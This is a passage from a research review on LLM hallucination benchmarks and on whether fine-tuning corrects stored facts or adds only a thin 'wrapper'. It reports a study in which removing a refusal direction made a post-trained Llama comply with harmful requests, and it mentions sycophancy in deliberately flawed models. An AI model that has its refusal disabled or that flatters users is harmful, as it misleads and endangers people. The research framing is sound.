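Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. A model could therefore find a real paper but be unable to check its details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. More of Claude's claims passed the check, but this may partly reflect a choice of sources that are easier to read rather than greater care in using them.

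Search did not lower the rate everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate rose by 2.1 points on legal cases and Claude's by 3.3 points on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so both increases could be due to chance.

Google's FACTS benchmark also has separate parts for answering from memory and answering with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports these accuracy figures:

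| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The best and worst of these models differ by 46 points when answering from memory and by 11 points with search, which suggests that search can partly make up for facts a model cannot recall. But the two parts use different questions, so the increases do not measure the effect of search alone. Claude failed to answer 69.4% of the memory questions correctly, and the accuracy figures don't show how many of those it answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer.

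### Rates that do not measure contradictions

None of these tests measures how often a model contradicts itself. Artificial Analysis asks each AA-Omniscience question only once, so it cannot tell whether the answer would change if the question were repeated or reworded. HalluHard compares claims with sources, but not with each other. If a model repeated an invented reference in all three turns, a consistency test would count the repetition in the model's favour.

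### Why the figures cannot isolate fine-tuning

Companies change several things between models, including size, pretraining data and fine-tuning. On HalluHard, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the standard GPT-5. Size could explain this trend, but so could differences in training. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's size and the computation used to pretrain it may have helped it take first place for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said that the model had 3 trillion parameters.

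Settings that leave the weights unchanged can matter just as much. On HalluHard's legal questions, Fan and colleagues varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before it answered:

| Reasoning setting | Hallucination rate | Claims found in the responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 1,267 |
| Low | 28.8% | 1,449 |
| Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 |
| High | 25.7% | 1,477 |

Turning reasoning from off to high lowered the hallucination rate by 20.7 points. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, both without reasoning, lowered it by only 6.4 points, from 52.8% to 46.4%. Reasoning can help a model recall stored facts, but it doesn't always reduce hallucinations. DeepSeek's model averaged 75.8% across the four fields without reasoning and 76.8% with it. More reasoning also tends to produce longer answers with more claims, and so more chances for error.

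Some results come from more than one model. The entry for Claude Fable 5 in the older version of AA-Omniscience names Claude Opus 4.8 as a "fallback", which suggests that Opus answers when Fable does not. Such a score measures the product customers use, not the effect of training on either model.

The SimpleQA comparison has the same limitation. Training a model to admit ignorance should make it abstain more often, so fine-tuning is a plausible reason that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains much more than o4-mini. But o4-mini is a different model, so its results can't be used to determine what gpt-5-thinking-mini would have done without that training. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, a developer would have to fine-tune the same pretrained model in two ways and test both versions with the same tools and reasoning settings.

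## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Some developers publish a model both before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the two versions' networks and answers. This comparison is relevant to a dispute about whether fine-tuning corrects a model's stored facts or only changes its output. Kumar and colleagues suspect that networks store a single concept in scattered pieces, in which case training on outputs would correct some pieces and miss others. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that strong models already store most well-documented facts and mainly need better access to them. Pres and colleagues blame the training objective, which scores answers one at a time, and want developers to change it.

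### The case for fragmented storage

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each active in different contexts. They call it entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind the person. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism that can be changed without disturbing the others.

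Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. Users of the website Picbreeder evolved one network by repeatedly picking images they liked from sets of random variations, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the finished image.

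The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye while leaving a recognizable skull. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any single weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden order in the trained network using a different choice of coordinates, and found none.

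Their evidence about language models comes from behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have merged its ways of adding, or it may have learned enough separate ones to pass the test. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. A simpler possible explanation for that failure is that replacing "I" with "you" creates pressure to change "am" to "are" as well.

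Critics cited by Kumar and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell and Keyon Vafa, question whether these networks have a coherent model of the world. In one well-known case, researchers found that a transformer trained on lists of legal Othello moves tracked the state of the board, which suggested that it had a world model. A later analysis found a large collection of narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

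If language models store facts this way, there is no single record for fine-tuning to correct. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network that uses one module for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. Teaching it a better arithmetic method in calculus would not improve its physics. They did not test this prediction on a language model or study fine-tuning.

### The case for better access

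The opposing view is that answers conflict because a model can recall a fact when a question is worded one way but not another. Calderon and colleagues, among others, provide evidence that models store many facts they often fail to produce. On this account, fine-tuning can help without teaching any facts, as it did when training on half-known questions improved recall of other half-known facts.

Under this view, some facts can still be hard to retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, had memorized biographies in a form that fine-tuning could not make retrievable from the person's name. Knowledge could also be somewhat fragmented, since a network could store a fact several times and fail to retrieve the right copy.

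### The case against the objective

Pres and colleagues argue that the usual objective takes no account of whether a model contradicts itself. Suppose models A and B each answer ten factual questions in two wordings. Model A answers five questions correctly in both wordings and gives the same wrong answer in both wordings to each of the other five. Model B answers every question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in the other. Both give 10 right answers out of 20, so an objective that awards a point for each right answer scores them equally, even though B contradicts itself on every question and A never does.

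Pres and colleagues accept that ordinary training could produce consistent answers if the data covered enough cases and the model was flexible enough. They doubt that coverage will improve much, because developers have already used most of the easily obtained text, so they propose rewarding agreement directly. Like the critics, they want a model's factual answers to rest on one internal "world state", but they try to achieve this through its outputs.

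Kumar and colleagues partly blame the objective too, but for a different reason. When researchers used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed target image, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. This suggests that optimizing for a fixed target causes some of the problem, whatever the algorithm. A consistency term is still part of a fixed target, so on this reasoning it might make the outputs agree without unifying the mechanisms that produce them.

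The three views lead to different expectations about a model that gives conflicting answers to reworded questions:

| View | Why the answers conflict | After training on one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented storage | Each wording uses a different record | Other wordings mostly stay as they were |
| Poor access | Some wordings do not reach a shared record | Other wordings improve if they use the same route |
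| Wrong objective | Training never compares the answers | Other wordings improve reliably only if training rewards agreement |

### Old abilities under a thin layer

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, so that they could define each ability exactly. In one experiment, nearly all the counting examples in pretraining involved counting the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*.

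This let the model take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding one. The shortcut correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and nine b's, which is wrong. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings where the shortcut worked, and they lost the ability to report the number of a's.

The old ability, however, had survived inside the network. A simple probe could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a low learning rate, which is common in practice, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count a's and reduced its performance on the new task. They call the small change that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper".

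They also retrained fine-tuned models on the original task. If pretraining had included enough examples of b, models recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 training steps. In the shortcut experiment, recovery took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model learning to count a's without this training history. The evidence that the ability survived is therefore weaker in this experiment than the pruning result suggests. Higher learning rates also changed the networks more deeply in some cases.

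A second test used models that write simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The most effective suppression method reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44–56% in the fine-tuned models and 31% in the control. After 300 steps, it was 69–81% in the fine-tuned models and 44% in the control. Fine-tuning had evidently left in place much of what the models used to write twists.

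If factuality tuning also adds only a wrapper, later training on an unrelated task could remove it and bring back the old errors. But these experiments involved counting and story features, not facts, and the counting task was designed to include a shortcut that reused an old ability. They show that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, but not how often this happens in large models.

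### Comparisons of larger models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, which means following what a text says about several things, such as which box contains which object. The researchers identified the circuit, the set of components that performs the task, in a pretrained model and three fine-tuned versions of it. By copying activations between models, they found that the original circuit still did the same job after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models performed better, and their circuits included additional components. The study covers only one task, and tracking information in a prompt does not require the model to recall stored facts.

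*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with two kinds of fine-tuned version, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with the developer's full post-training. The models had to label statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" as true or false.

To find where a network processes the fact, Du and colleagues ran it on this false statement and replaced the representation at one layer and one token with the one from "The city of Paris is in France". They then measured

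score = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

A high score means the replaced representation carries information that makes the statement true. Repeating the replacement for every layer and token gives a map of where this information is. The maps before and after fine-tuning were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 for the Llama models on seven sets of statements, one of which came from facts in the fine-tuning data.

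These correlations may overstate how similar the networks are, because Du and colleagues set all scores in the lower half of the range to zero, which removes many small differences. The maps also record only a layer and a position in the text. Fine-tuning could change the network's answers about many individual facts without changing where it processes them, so the result is compatible with factual forgetting.

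They then copied representations between models. Representations from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned models, but those from the fine-tuned models often failed in the pretrained one. They conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. Describing fine-tuning only as a thin layer would leave out these additions.

### Truthfulness, refusal and confidence

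Du and colleagues also looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates true statements from false ones:

truthfulness direction = average representation of true statements − average representation of false statements

The direction was very similar before and after fine-tuning. A probe built from the pretrained Llama classified statements from their representations in the fully post-trained version with 81–99% accuracy on six sets. A probe built from the post-trained model itself scored 82–99%, and the two differed by at most 4 points on any set. Adding or subtracting the pretrained model's direction also switched the post-trained model's labels between true and false about as well as using the post-trained model's own direction.

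Refusal of harmful requests gave a different result. Du and colleagues calculated a direction for refusal in the same way and applied it to the post-trained Llama. Removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones:

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
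|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| The post-trained model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Pretrained model | 95% | 8% |

The pretrained model's direction had almost no effect, so post-training had substantially changed how the network controls refusal. Training a model to abstain might do something similar. But Du and colleagues did not test abstention, and Ferrando and colleagues found that a chat model declined questions about unknown names by using a signal already present before fine-tuning.

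Fine-tuning also changes confidence, and Du and colleagues examined whether "entropy neurons" were the cause. These neurons spread out or concentrate the output probabilities without changing which token ranks first, much as temperature does. The models had largely the same entropy neurons before and after fine-tuning, so these neurons do not explain the change.

### Whether different questions use the same record

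A model with a stable truthfulness direction may still store the same fact more than once. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested for this by asking models for the same facts in different formats, including open questions, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and true-or-false.

One study tested OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. It used 105 copies of the model saved during training, 100 of them from pretraining. If all question formats drew on one record of a fact, a model that could name France's capital in answer to an open question should also name it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the model did not do so by the expected point in training. The figure was 50.3% for a model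 with 32 billion parameters, though it fell to 33.5% with a stricter threshold for counting a fact as learned.

Part of this gap may exist because some formats are harder than others. A weak association between France and Paris may be enough to choose Paris from four options but not to produce the name. Facts that a model learned in a recognition format, such as multiple choice, carried over to most other formats only 3–42% of the time. Facts that it could produce carried over 40–90% of the time. The failures in this second group are better evidence of separate records, because a model that can produce an answer should usually be able to recognize it.

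Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other fine-tuned models for the components behind one fact in one format. A training procedure selected as few attention heads and feed-forward neurons as possible, subject to these conditions:

- Switching the components off should prevent the right answer.
- Copying their activity into a run where placeholders replace the subject's name should restore it.
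- Neither change should affect other facts in that format or the same fact in other formats.

They found such components throughout. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching the components off lowered accuracy on the target questions by 29–89%. Accuracy fell by no more than 8% on the same facts in other formats or on other facts in the same format. Copying the components' activity recovered 69–102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject.

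This is the most direct evidence here for fragmented facts in language models. But the procedure penalized effects on other formats, so it shows that separable components exist and does not rule out shared ones. The components also worked on new wordings within the same format, so the results support separate records for different kinds of question more than for different paraphrases. They could help explain why a model rejects its own answer, since producing and judging an answer are different formats, but they do less to explain why it answers two similarly worded questions differently.

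Elhelo and colleagues also connect fragmentation with access. For landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, switching off a format's own components lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly and by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off another format's components lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11–31% when it reasoned first. Reasoning therefore seems to use records that direct answers do not. Better access and fragmented storage can both be part of the explanation, because a model may need better access when its records are separate.

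### Whether a changed fact spreads to its consequences

One of Elhelo and colleagues' questions asks for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis. The model has to get from the oasis to Egypt and from Egypt to Cairo. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on the invented claim that the oasis is in Spain. A consistent model would then change its answers as follows:

| Question | Before | After |
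|---|---|---|
| Which country contains the Kharga Oasis? | Egypt | Spain |
| Is the Kharga Oasis in Egypt? | Yes | No |
| What is the capital of the country that contains it? | Cairo | Madrid |
| What is that country's official language? | Arabic | Spanish |
| What is the capital of Egypt? | Cairo | Cairo |

The last question tests whether the change has spread too far. If the model derives the capital and the language from a single record of the country, changing that record should correct both. If it has a separate association between the oasis and Arabic, it may answer "Spain" to the first question and "Arabic" to the fourth.

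Tests often find that such changes don't extend to related facts. Elhelo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cohen and colleagues in which edited facts often failed to carry over to related questions. The reversal curse is an extreme example because the reversed fact follows immediately from the original.

Models can use some facts learned in fine-tuning to answer new questions, but this doesn't prove that they store each fact in a single place. Elhelo and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Feng and colleagues found that models store facts from fine-tuning redundantly across layers, and that these copies support different kinds of multi-step question. A model can therefore answer a new question correctly because training happened to store the fact in several useful places.

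Elhelo and colleagues removed facts instead of replacing them. They found separate components for two-step questions, so editing only the components for the direct question could leave Cairo as the answer to the third question. The reasoning results also suggest that a model could recover a deleted fact from components for other formats. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and its effects may spread further than those of these deliberately narrow interventions.

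Pres and colleagues propose directly training the model so that when it learns a fact, it also updates every answer that the fact entails or contradicts. Training for agreement alone is not enough, because the model could also make its answers agree by going back to its earlier answer, "Egypt". Training must therefore also preserve the new fact.

### Training on activations instead of answers

If the fault lies in the representations, training them directly might work better than training the model's answers. In 2025, Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training, which does this. Africa and Mani compare it with bias-augmented training.

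Both methods use pairs of prompts. A clean prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. The other prompt adds a misleading cue, in this case a user who believes that the answer is 14. Bias-augmented training matches the answers to the two prompts, while activation consistency training reduces

distance = √[Σ (activation with cue − activation without cue)²]

across all layers and the token positions in the prompt. If the activations at one point were (3, 1) with the cue and (0, 5) without it, the distance would be √(9 + 16) = 5. The training algorithm holds the clean activations fixed, so that the model changes its response to the cue and not to the clean prompt.

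Africa and Mani's results don't suggest that activation training avoids the dangers of answer training. In their deliberately flawed models, neither method reduced sycophancy in more than 42% of runs. Both methods can fail for the same reason. If the model's processing of the clean prompt already leads to flattery, training the model to match that processing, or the answer it produces, will preserve the flattery.

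Similar activations don't guarantee matching answers. Fierro and colleagues compared LLaMA models' activations for paraphrases and for unrelated statements. How much closer the paraphrases were to each other had almost no correlation with how consistently a model answered. A small difference in activations may matter a lot if it decides between two tokens, and a large one may reflect only a change of style. Activation training could do harm if it removes a difference that should affect the answer, such as one caused by a user's valid correction.

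Conversely, training on outputs can affect representations. The self-distillation method of Kaplan and colleagues constrains a model's outputs, but it also limited how far the representations of known places moved. They did not compare it with activation training, but their result counts against the claim that training on outputs can only correct those outputs without changing the representations behind them. A direct comparison would require training the same model on the same related facts with each method, then testing it on new kinds of question. Africa and Mani's experiments do not provide this comparison because they concern misleading cues and harmful behaviour.

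### What "underlying representation" has to mean

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "underlying representation" can mean the activations during one answer, a direction that separates true from false statements, or the weights that produce a fact. Fine-tuning could change one of these without changing another. Du and colleagues found a stable truthfulness direction, but that direction does not store individual facts, such as the capital of France.

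A usable definition needs to connect the representation to more than one answer. One option is to say that two questions share a representation of a fact to the extent that changing the components behind one answer also changes the other. Elhelo and colleagues measure something close to this with an entanglement score:

entanglement = [(1 − loss on the target) + loss on other facts + loss on other formats] / 3

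If switching off some components lowers accuracy by 80% on the target, 4% on other facts and 7% on other formats, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.10, which indicates that the components are nearly separate. The average score was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces an answer and 0.21 for those in which it recognizes one.

However, this score does not depend only on how much the formats share components. If the same intervention lowered accuracy on the target by only 47%, the score would rise to 0.21 without any additional effect on other formats. That smaller drop might occur because the target's components overlap with those for other formats, so the procedure could not switch them off completely, or because the procedure missed some of them. The separate losses on other formats are easier to interpret than the combined score.

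Better answers alone cannot show that a representation has changed. Jain and colleagues' model could give the right number of b's by counting a's, and Kumar and colleagues' two networks drew the same skull in different ways. A fine-tuned model might likewise answer every tested wording correctly by using a separate record for each. This would matter only for wordings, formats or facts outside the training data.

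A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Even a probe that works on every wording of a fact doesn't prove that the network has a single record of it, since several records could produce similar activations. Interventions come closer to showing what the network uses, but their results depend on which components researchers change and by how much.

A more decisive experiment would combine these methods. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on facts in a single format, and another on the same facts with a reward for agreement. They would test both copies on formats and consequences missing from the training data, and repeat Elhelo and colleagues' interventions before and after training. If training had unified the records, switching off the components for one format should impair answers in the other formats more than it did before training.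 If training had only improved access to the records, answers could improve without this increase in impairment. Briefly retraining both copies on unrelated data would then show whether the improvement lasts or disappears, as Jain and colleagues' wrappers did.
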